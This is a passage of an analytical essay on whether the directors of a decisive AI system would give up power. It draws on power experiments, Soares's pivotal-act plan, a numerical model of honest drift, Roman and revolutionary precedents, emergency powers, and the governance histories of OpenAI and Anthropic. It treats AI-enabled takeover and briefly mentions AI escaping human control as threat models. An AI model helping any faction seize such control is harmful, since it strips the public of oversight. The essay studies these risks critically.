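The experiments are evidence against the idea that decent people who have said publicly what a responsible leader should do will then do it without supervision. The Swiss students were ordinary people whom nobody had selected for ambition, and most of them broke the standard they had set themselves for one to three dollars at a time. In a 2012 study that *Notes on the Psychology of Power* also describes, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what a fair division would be, had them play for real money a week later, and asked again. The players who had changed their idea of fairness to fit their role and what they had done were mostly those who had behaved selfishly from a strong position.

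We can't use these experiments to estimate how often people who control decisive AI would abuse it. In the most powerful condition, 78% of leaders took an antisocial option, but a different payment table would have given a different number. It is also unclear whether larger stakes would make abuse more or less common. A bigger prize tempts more people, but students who pocket an extra $8 because it is only a game might be appalled at the idea of diverting a system that governs every AI laboratory on Earth, because they would know the consequences were real.

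The Swiss leaders were also younger and less experienced than the directors of an AI project would be. They were 21 on average and had held power for less than a morning. The directors would have reputations to protect and years of practice in justifying their decisions, and an experiment lasting fifteen rounds can't show how five years in the post would change them. They would also have competed for the job, so any effect of selection would add to any effect of power.

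In one respect, the dictator game is closer to control of decisive AI than most real offices are, because the followers cannot object and the leader cannot lose the position or go to prison. Bendahan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since most leaders think about getting caught, but a group with decisive AI might not have to. Most of the students who received the most power in the game took more than they had said was right, even though they briefly had no rivals to fear. This is some evidence against the argument, which some people make, that a ruler with nothing left to fear would become more generous.

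## How does a group with decisive power drift from its stated aims?

The 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, by Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, outlines a plan for directors who intend to give up their power. Soares would like a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI, but sees none, and expects the job to fall to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. Soares argues that this group should first end the immediate danger that somebody destroys the world with AI, then leave the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process in which people's moral views can keep developing. The group should not write its own opinions into the result, or those of any company, government or nation. To illustrate the risk, Soares asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to fix their morals in place permanently.

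Soares admits that control of decisive AI creates an enormous moral hazard (a situation in which people can gain by taking risks that others bear), but thinks capable people in charge would probably resist it. He argues that a group that can align a powerful AI without killing everyone has shown unusual competence and good sense, and he expects such people to be more willing than most to pass power on. Most of them, he thinks, would see that freezing their present opinions would turn out badly even by their own standards. He adds that researchers have worked for years on ways of handing over power, that many of these look feasible, and that there will be time to do it carefully once nobody is about to destroy the world. Soares also says that, contrary to what a cynic would have predicted, all the serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own preferences on the future.

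These reasons describe certain researchers better than they forecast what directors will do. The directors may include a head of government who has not shown any skill at alignment, and Soares offers no evidence that people with this skill are more willing to give up power. What people say before they have power is also weak evidence of how they will use it, since most of the Swiss business students broke a standard they had endorsed earlier the same day.

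The plan also sets no date for the directors to give up power. Soares sensibly advises against rushing any permanent decision, but somebody has to keep the danger away while humanity thinks, and the directors still hold power during that time. Nor does the plan define "healthy". One reader objected that no procedure is neutral and that anyone who picks one will be guided by their own values. So the directors would have to judge whether the danger had passed and whether their successors were fit to take over, even though their own power would depend on the answers.

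### How honest people end up staying

Suppose the twelve directors of the AI company have sincerely promised to hand their system to an international body when the two-year scheme of exemptions ends. As the date approaches, they hold a review.

If the directors hand over the system now, the chance of a disaster in the coming year is 10%, because the new body is inexperienced and its members distrust one another. If they keep it for another year, the chance is 15%, because one of them might misuse it, or all of them might make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Both figures are invented, and for now they stay the same from year to year. The directors correctly estimate the danger of handing over, but they count only half of the danger they pose themselves, because they know they mean well and remember their careful decisions better than their lucky ones. They put the danger of keeping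 the system at 7.5%, which is less than 10%, so they keep it.

More generally, let *h* be the risk of handing over, *k* the true risk of keeping power, and *b* the share of *k* that the directors recognise. They stay if

b·k < h,

although they ought to stay only if *k* < *h*. With *h* at 10% and *b* at one half, they choose wrongly whenever *k* lies between 10% and 20%. If *k* were higher than that, even these directors would see that they had to go. The bias does its damage where the case for leaving is sound but not overwhelming.

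A year later the directors hold another review, with the same figures and the same bias, and reach the same answer. Repeated reviews would help if their mistakes were random. A group with an even chance of going wrong at each review would have only about a 3% chance of going wrong five times in a row, but a group with a constant bias goes wrong every time. The directors believe the risk of disaster over five years is 32%. It is actually 56%, and it would have been 41% under the international body.

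Experience does not correct the directors' estimate either. Five years without a disaster would happen 68% of the time if their estimate of a 7.5% annual risk were right, and 44% of the time if the true figure were 15%. Five quiet years are therefore mild evidence for their estimate, even though it is wrong, and strong evidence against it would come only from a disaster.

An unbiased outsider with the same information as the directors would compare 15% with 10% and order the handover at the first review. But an outsider who hoped to run the international body might halve the 10%, and would then demand a handover even when the directors were the safer choice.

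These conclusions assume a bias of that size, and some directors may judge themselves fairly. If keeping power really carried a risk of 7.5%, the directors would be right to stay, and it would be a mistake to force them out. But fair-minded and biased directors would give the public the same explanation, and both would believe it.

Delay also makes handing over more dangerous. The international body is ready to take over in the second year, but when the directors postpone the handover, governments cut its budget and its best people find other jobs. A year later the risk of handing over really has risen, to say 13%. The directors are right that it has risen, although their own postponement caused it. If the risk passes 15%, the unbiased outsider will also tell them to stay.

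New jobs for the AI have a similar effect. While checking applications for exemption, the AI finds that a government has hidden a stockpile of chips. The directors order a sixth job, a search of shipping records for other stockpiles. The government retaliates by arresting some of the company's staff, so the directors order a seventh, to watch for further threats. Each job has a limit and responds to a real danger, but the seventh runs until a year after the directors had meant to leave.

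Meanwhile, the group's membership changes. At the first review, seven directors discount their own risk and five do not, so the group votes seven to five to stay. Three of the five resign because they do not want to share responsibility for a broken promise. Their resignations are honourable but make the handover less likely, because the remaining directors choose replacements who "understand the difficulties", and the next vote is ten to two.

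Nobody in this story lies, and nobody set out to rule. An investigator looking for bad motives among the twelve would not find any.

### Eighty-five Roman dictatorships

Few groups in history have had anything close to decisive capability, but many people have received extraordinary power on the understanding that they would give it back. The Roman Republic regularly granted power on these terms. When a crisis called for a single commander, one of the two consuls, the Republic's chief magistrates, named a dictator to deal with a stated problem. By custom, the dictator served until the problem was solved or for six months, whichever came first. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 such terms between 501 and 202 BC. No dictator seized the state during any of them. Cincinnatus, whom later ages admired for giving up the office after fifteen days, was unusual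 only in how quickly he did it.

Devereaux attributes this mainly to limits on dictators' power. The other magistrates stayed in office and could refuse to cooperate with a dictator who overstayed. A dictator could not make laws alone and had no authority over the tribunes, officials who protected the interests of ordinary citizens and could obstruct public business. The soldiers were a citizen militia, and six months was too short to win their loyalty against the state. Ambitious dictators also had a reason to finish early, because doing so earned them a reputation for public spirit that was useful in later politics.

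The Romans also dealt with dictators who took on extra tasks. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus became dictator to hammer a ceremonial nail into a temple wall, a rite against plague. He started raising troops for a war instead. He had to resign before the campaign began and faced prosecution the following year.

The figure of 85 makes the system look somewhat better than it was. In around twenty cases during the first two wars with Carthage, the dictator only had to hold an election, so he had little temptation to keep power. Historians also put little trust in the stories about the earliest dictators, which Roman authors wrote down centuries later. But the better-documented dictators include experienced generals with armies, who also gave up power.

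The Romans then stopped appointing dictators for well over a century. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had won a civil war and occupied Rome, forced an assembly to vote him the old title with new powers while his soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand. His task was to reform the constitution. He could legislate by decree, the tribunes could not obstruct him, and his term had no time limit.

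Yet Sulla resigned within about three years. Devereaux calls him brutal and cruel, but thinks he sincerely believed in the Republic and was trying to repair it. The repair failed, and Sulla's former lieutenants began undoing his reforms before he died in 78 BC. One reform did lasting harm by keeping the consuls in Italy, which left the Senate dependent on long special commands abroad. Julius Caesar commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC and then led it against the state.

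Caesar took the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, for about a year in 48, for ten years in 46 and for life early in 44. These lengthening terms resemble the twelve directors' postponements, but Devereaux thinks Caesar already had permanent control and was looking for a respectable title for it. A leader who planned all along to keep power can leave the same record as one who drifted into keeping it, so it is hard to count cases of either.

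Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome before they became dictators, with armies they had commanded for years. Devereaux concludes that safeguards outside the dictatorship, such as short commands and an elite willing to compromise, mattered more than the rules of the office itself. Short commands would be no safeguard with a powerful, obedient AI, because it would follow its directors from the first day, whereas Sulla's soldiers had served under him for more than half a decade by the time he took Rome for good.

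### A mandate that came up every month

Revolutionary France gave emergency power to a committee instead of one man. The National Convention, the elected assembly that governed the country, set up the Committee of Public Safety in April 1793, when foreign armies were invading and much of the west was in revolt. The Convention appointed the Committee's members, twelve by that autumn, for only a month at a time. It could have dismissed them at the end of any month, but it renewed their mandate every time from that autumn until the following summer.

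The Committee's work grew steadily. In October 1793 the Convention put aside the constitution that voters had approved that summer and declared that the government would remain "revolutionary" until there was peace. In April 1794 the Convention replaced the ministries with twelve commissions that answered to the Committee. In 1791 Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, had asked an earlier assembly to abolish the death penalty. The Committee oversaw the Terror, a campaign of repression that killed at least 35,000 people.

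In the autumn of 1793 the military threat to France was real, and an impartial observer might well have advised the Committee of Public Safety to carry on with emergency rule. That advice would have been hard to defend by the next summer, when French armies had recovered and a victory at Fleurus on 26 June 1794 had opened the way into Belgium. If the Committee had been responding only to the military threat, the killing should have slowed down. But a law of 10 June, drafted by two of the Committee's members, denied defendants a lawyer and left the revolutionary court in Paris only two verdicts, acquittal and death. Over the next seven weeks the court sent nearly 1,400 people to the guillotine, more than in the whole previous year.

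The monthly vote did not stop this because the deputies who voted were not safe from the Committee they were reviewing. Georges Danton, who had sat on the original Committee, wanted to ease the repression. He was guillotined in April 1794 with Marie-Jean Hérault de Séchelles, one of the twelve. After that, a deputy who thought the emergency was over had good reason to keep quiet. The deputies acted only in late July, when Robespierre threatened colleagues without naming them and silence no longer seemed safe either. They had him arrested and executed, and within days they ruled that a quarter of the Committee must leave every month.

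The Convention had the same legal standing as the unbiased outsider in the worked example. It had the formal power to end the arrangement from the first month, but it did not use that power until more than a year later, when fear of death had become widespread.

### The American atomic monopoly

From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Some people urged it to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would let no country outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control. Either course would have come close to a pivotal act, but President Truman took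 neither.

The American government did propose a handover in the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government treated its own good faith as obvious and asked the other to take the risk of acting first, and the talks failed. Officials in Washington may have been right that disarming first was dangerous, but like the twelve directors, they both held the power and decided when it was safe to give it up.

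So the United States showed restraint but did not give power back, and it held back partly out of weakness. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and had sent most of its wartime army home. In 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack would kill about 2.7 million people and still not make the Soviet Union surrender. Truman also had to deal with Congress, allies within reach of the Soviet army, and an election in 1948. A government with decisive capability would have had a much better chance of success and fewer people to persuade.

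The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence that leaders with decisive power don't always try to make it permanent. For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its leaders did not use it to secure a permanent advantage, although respected people urged them to. But the monopoly ended because the Soviet Union caught up, and no rival could catch up with directors whose AI had shut down every other project.

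### States of emergency in modern democracies

Many modern constitutions allow a head of government to declare a state of emergency and bypass some of the usual checks. Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. That is enough cases to look for a statistical pattern, whereas a few examples of generals and committees are too few.

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) examines states of emergency and democratic decline in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. It combines two sources on declared emergencies with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that collects assessments of each country's democracy from more than 3,000 experts. Lührmann and Rooney described their method for general readers in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The ratings showed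 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, they found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), puts the figure at 75%.

These figures are relative. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The estimate also changed considerably between two versions covering the same number of countries and the same years, so it probably depends on choices made in the analysis. Good Authority reports that 86% of the declines that did coincide with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

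Cause and effect are much harder to establish. Emergency powers might give leaders the means to weaken democracy, but a leader who already intended to weaken it might declare an emergency as a pretext, or the crisis itself might do the damage. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. Their analysis cannot show whether emergencies are only a symptom of democratic decline or also contribute to it.

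Other research suggests that emergency powers may not be the whole explanation. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics, and less through emergency powers. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* argues that causation can also run from emergency powers to crises, because leaders who would gain strong powers in a crisis have a reason to invite one. It tries to separate the two directions by using how specific a country's constitution is to predict the strength of its emergency powers. This works only if a constitution's specificity has no other connection with conflict, which is hard to be sure of.

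Natural disasters offer a better test, since no leader decides when an earthquake will happen. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline. He did find one for emergencies that governments declared over man-made events at home. Emergency powers alone seem not to damage a democracy when there is no opponent to use them against. Another possible reason is that a conspiracy, unlike a flood, has no visible end, because nobody can certify that the last conspirator has gone. It would be similarly hard to certify that nobody is secretly building an AI.

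Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency rules had certain designs. The rules may have less influence on whether leaders declare an emergency at all. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters when the constitution makes it easy, but not more over political turmoil, which suggests that leaders who feel threatened declare them either way.

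*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) examines five countries that had been stable democracies and had since declined. Because all five declined, the study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline, but it does show how this can happen. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary*, Hungary had been under one emergency after another since 2015, first over migration, then the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine, and sometimes under more than one at once. The emergency powers often had nothing to do with the crisis that justified them. They expanded much as the twelve directors' list of tasks did, although Viktor Orbán's government had started to weaken the courts and the press years earlier, and few observers would describe it as a group of sincere people who lost their way.

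President Erdoğan's government declared a state of emergency in Turkey after a failed coup in 2016, and under it dismissed more than 140,000 people and jailed more than 40,000. It also rewrote the constitution, so the president kept the power to rule by decree after the emergency ended in 2018. Good Authority points out that even an opposition that wins power after such a period has less reason to restore the old rules, because the new ones favour it. The same would apply to whoever took over a powerful AI system from its first directors.

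### The people who gave power back

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Martial law was over by morning. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the public mobilised quickly, parliamentary staff resisted, and some of the security forces hesitated. Yoon was forced to give up the power he had claimed, partly because he depended on soldiers who were free to hesitate.

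The early Roman dictators did give back their power, and their position made that easier, whatever their characters were like. The consuls and other magistrates had stayed in office and could take over the next morning. Soares's directors would have to hand over to a process that somebody still has to build, and they would decide when it was ready. The dictators' tasks also mostly had an end that anyone could recognise, such as a beaten enemy or a completed election. Guarding the world against dangerous AI has no such end, because the danger lasts as long as anybody is able to build it.

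A dictator who stepped down after three weeks could also leave safely, because he had made few enemies and could look forward to the rest of his career. People who have used their power harshly have more to fear, and so do their subordinates. Devereaux notes that Sulla's soldiers knew their service might look like a crime against the Republic if he lost. Every harsh decision therefore gives directors, and everyone who helped them, another reason to stay in power, so drift that begins as an honest misjudgement can become partly selfish.

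Sulla himself fits none of this. He resigned even though he had thousands of enemies, no deadline and nobody able to remove him. His resignation may be the best support in this history for Soares's confidence that conviction can be enough. But he left only after he had rewritten the constitution as he wanted it and killed many of the people who would have objected. Directors of a powerful AI could similarly arrange the world to suit themselves before handing over power as promised, with much less bloodshed.

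## Have AI developers kept to their stated aims so far?

No AI company yet holds decisive capability, so nobody can observe how the directors of one would behave. The closest evidence is what the leading developers have done with promises they made when they were smaller. This evidence is imperfect because the companies still face rivals, investors, courts and regulators. A company might break a promise only because a competitor is catching up, or keep one only because a state official insists.

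When a company departs from a promise, its directors may have changed their aims or put their own interests first, or circumstances may have made the promise a bad way to pursue their original aims. Companies nearly always blame circumstances, and they are often partly right.

### Five people and the good of the world

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has left the fullest record because a dispute between its founders went to court. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, suggested to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, and Musk agreed to everything.

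OpenAI started that December as a nonprofit. Musk wrote the following April that the founders had created it to keep the power of AI widely distributed, so that no single company or person would control it. They were especially worried about Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. But Altman's plan didn't quite fit this aim, because five trustees would still control the technology, even if they held it on everybody's behalf.

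OpenAI's name suggested that it would share its research, and Musk later accused it in a lawsuit of abandoning an open-source mission. But three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". So the founders had already agreed in private on a change that later looked like drift, and outsiders could not have known.

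### What the founders feared in one another

By the summer of 2017, the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

Musk was willing, but wanted to run the new company. He asked for a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and the right to appoint four of the first seven board members. He said his control would soon shrink to about a quarter of the votes, on a board that would have perhaps sixteen members if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

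Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they changed their minds and sent Musk and Altman an email, which OpenAI (2024) later published in a selection of emails that supports its side of the quarrel. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They did not accuse him of lying about this, but they expected him to keep absolute control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary".

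Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. They expected to be the indispensable staff, yet they themselves noticed the weakening of the human check that Davidson describes.

Sutskever and Brockman were almost as hard on Altman in the email. They wrote that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough.

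In a private journal entry from that September, reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Musk vs. Altman*, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Refusing Musk therefore served both OpenAI's public aim and Brockman's hopes of wealth. Read alone, the email might suggest that the refusal was mostly due to principle, and the journal that it was mostly due to greed. But both documents mention both motives, and there is no obvious way to tell which one decided the matter.

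Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after the email arrived and said he would give no more money unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about it. In November, Altman and Brockman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote in the journal that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. OpenAI did need the money, and Musk himself had written in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should "forget it". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's 2026 testimony that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Altman said this while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. If it is true, the warning about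 a dictatorship may have understated the danger.

### A promise that mattered most if OpenAI won

The 2019 subsidiary kept much of the original idea because it capped investors' profits. With a cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $1 billion could take out at most $100 billion. If the investment grew to $500 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $400 billion. Brockman wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would return to the world.

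OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. (Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.) The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit formally in charge. It also removed the profit caps, and in exchange the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27%.

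OpenAI presented this as continuity. Its chair, Bret Taylor, argued that the business and the nonprofit have the same mission and that the nonprofit will have more to spend on it as the company grows. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The attorneys general won some real safeguards. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

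Overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* pointed out that the boards were identical except for one member, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the nonprofit's directors dismissed the business's directors, nearly all of them would be dismissing themselves. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two people on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the business's board. A critic named Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The most obvious possible counterexample is the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

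In explaining the end of the caps, Altman wrote that they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but that there were now many good AGI companies. Obsolete argues that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so nobody would use political capital to remove them unless investors thought such success was a real possibility. This seems right, because in a world of many evenly matched companies, few investors would ever reach a cap of 100 times their money, and keeping the cap would cost them little.

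The caps would have mattered most, and the public would have needed them most, if OpenAI had come to dominate. Obsolete cites an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus extra shares that the agreement promises if the company grows more than tenfold. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the nonprofit may well be better off with that stake than with the caps.

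OpenAI also argued that its old structure deterred investors, telling California's attorney general that many had declined to invest because of it. Luigi Zingales, an economist who opposed the restructuring, doubted that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money really constrained fundraising. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the investors said in private. They can read the new terms, though, and the attorneys general can go to court over them. The public had no such access or recourse with the founders' understandings of 2016. The stated mission has not changed. Building AI had become far more expensive than anyone planned for in 2015, but that does not explain why the caps had to go, and investors' interests seem to have prevailed.

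### What the jury decided

Musk sued in August 2024, when he was running a competing company, xAI. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of OpenAI, to which he had given about $38 million in its early years. He asked the court to undo the conversion, remove both men and award more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and the nine jurors rejected the case on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours.

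The jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late. One claim was for breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets against the purpose they were given for), and the other was for unjust enrichment. The time limits were three years for the first and two for the second, according to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. The charitable trust claim could survive only if Musk had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021. He said he had realised what was happening only in late 2022, when he heard of a $10 billion investment by Microsoft. OpenAI pointed to the 2017 talks in which Musk had helped to plan a for-profit company, and to the subsidiary it had announced in 2019.

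The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors found both claims out of time and, following the instructions on the verdict form, skipped the remaining questions. They never decided whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether anyone had grown rich unjustly, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him.

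Each side described the decision to its own advantage. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Savitt also said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. That overstates the jury's finding. The jury disbelieved Musk about when he knew of the conduct he sued over, but it did not decide what Altman and Brockman had promised him.

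Musk might have lost on the other questions too. Sam Brunson, a law professor whom Roytburg interviewed, says donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course unless somebody deceived them when they gave. He doubts that Musk had an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary. A victory for either side would have shown little about whether OpenAI still serves humanity, because the judge repeatedly stopped the lawyers from presenting evidence on AI safety.

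The trial was useful to outsiders mainly because it made documents public. Brockman's journal entries came out more than eight years after he wrote them, and only because a wealthy co-founder with a grudge went to court. People who controlled decisive AI would be unlikely to let a court obtain records like these.

### Two reversals at Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has made more specific safety promises than most of its competitors. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that contains no firm promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also said that governments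 were less interested in regulating AI safety than it had hoped. The new policy requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and separately sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

Kaplan's argument is respectable, since the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops and careless ones do not. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful mainly because it holds when stopping is inconvenient. The hope that others would follow had since weakened. That is a real change in circumstances, but it was a reason to do what was also best for Anthropic's business. Both versions of the policy are public, but people outside the company cannot tell whether the old one would soon have forced a pause.

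The other reversal was about money from authoritarian governments. Anthropic had turned down Saudi investment in 2024. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. Amodei admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it. He argued that the region had so much capital that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without it. OpenAI's founders had reasoned the same way in 2017. Each group believed it had to remain at the front to do any good, and that belief can make almost any compromise seem to serve the mission if it brings in enough money. Amodei's memo was unusually frank about the drawbacks, but he wrote it for employees, not the public.

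### Power the companies held back from using

There is also evidence of restraint, most of it from 2026. In April Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for general sale, saying it was too good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a time, and its stated reason has some outside support. In June the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

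The restriction lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company may have been acting out of self-interest, or it may have been doing what it had said it would do once it had safeguards. Neither the limited release nor the later launch required a change of aims. But while the restriction lasted, Anthropic alone chose who could use an exceptionally powerful tool for breaking into computers, so keeping this dangerous capability from criminals also concentrated it in the hands of one company and the partners it picked.

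On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This wait at least addresses the right danger, because Cotra thinks such research is how a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

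It is a small step, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The delay also depends entirely on the company's own judgement. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and no rule required it to delay this time. Choosing to do so is to its credit, but such a choice protects the public only as long as the same people keep making it. Outsiders can check when Anthropic releases a model, but they cannot easily check when it starts training one or whether it would have been ready to start six weeks earlier.

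The discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December gave them something closer to the power that people who control decisive AI would have. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such knowledge can be extremely valuable to thieves and spies, but it loses much of its value once the owners of vulnerable systems replace them. The companies told the United States government first, and their joint statement withheld the names of the algorithms and the methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

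In this case, the companies' interests matched their aims, because they depend on secure communications themselves and using the weaknesses would have been a crime. A company that alone knew about the weaknesses would have faced a harder test of its commitment to those aims. But two developers found weaknesses independently, so neither could have counted on keeping such an advantage for long.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, has partly confirmed the announcement. It said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and posed no immediate threat. The public has to take the rest on trust, including how long the companies had known and what else their models have found. Withholding the methods is sensible, because publishing them would help attackers, but it leaves two companies and a few governments knowing something about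 everyone's security that the public doesn't. Other governments might reasonably ask why the American government was told first.

### Altman's warning

Altman had talked about this sort of concentration in August 2026, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports his worry that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that nobody else would have a say. Altman also feared that AI might escape human control, but he thought this fear could itself produce the concentration. People who are frightened enough feel "a need to protect the world", he said, and become willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation of AI.

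Altman's argument fits the plans for a pivotal act rather well, because those plans use the danger of a disaster to justify giving a few people so much power. It also fits the limited release of Mythos and the secrecy about cryptography, in which his company took part. But the argument is convenient for Altman, whose company would face the regulation and is one of the handful he was warning about. Wheatley notes that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two open ones in 2025.

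Twelve days after the interview, Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accused AI companies generally of professing support for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. The charge applies to Altman, who told Senra that people should "deeply control the future" but has not put OpenAI's decisions about what to build to a public vote. Even if people consent by choosing to use ChatGPT, they consent only for themselves, and people who had never used it would also suffer if AI escaped human control, as Altman fears it might.

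## How could one faction take control of the directing group?

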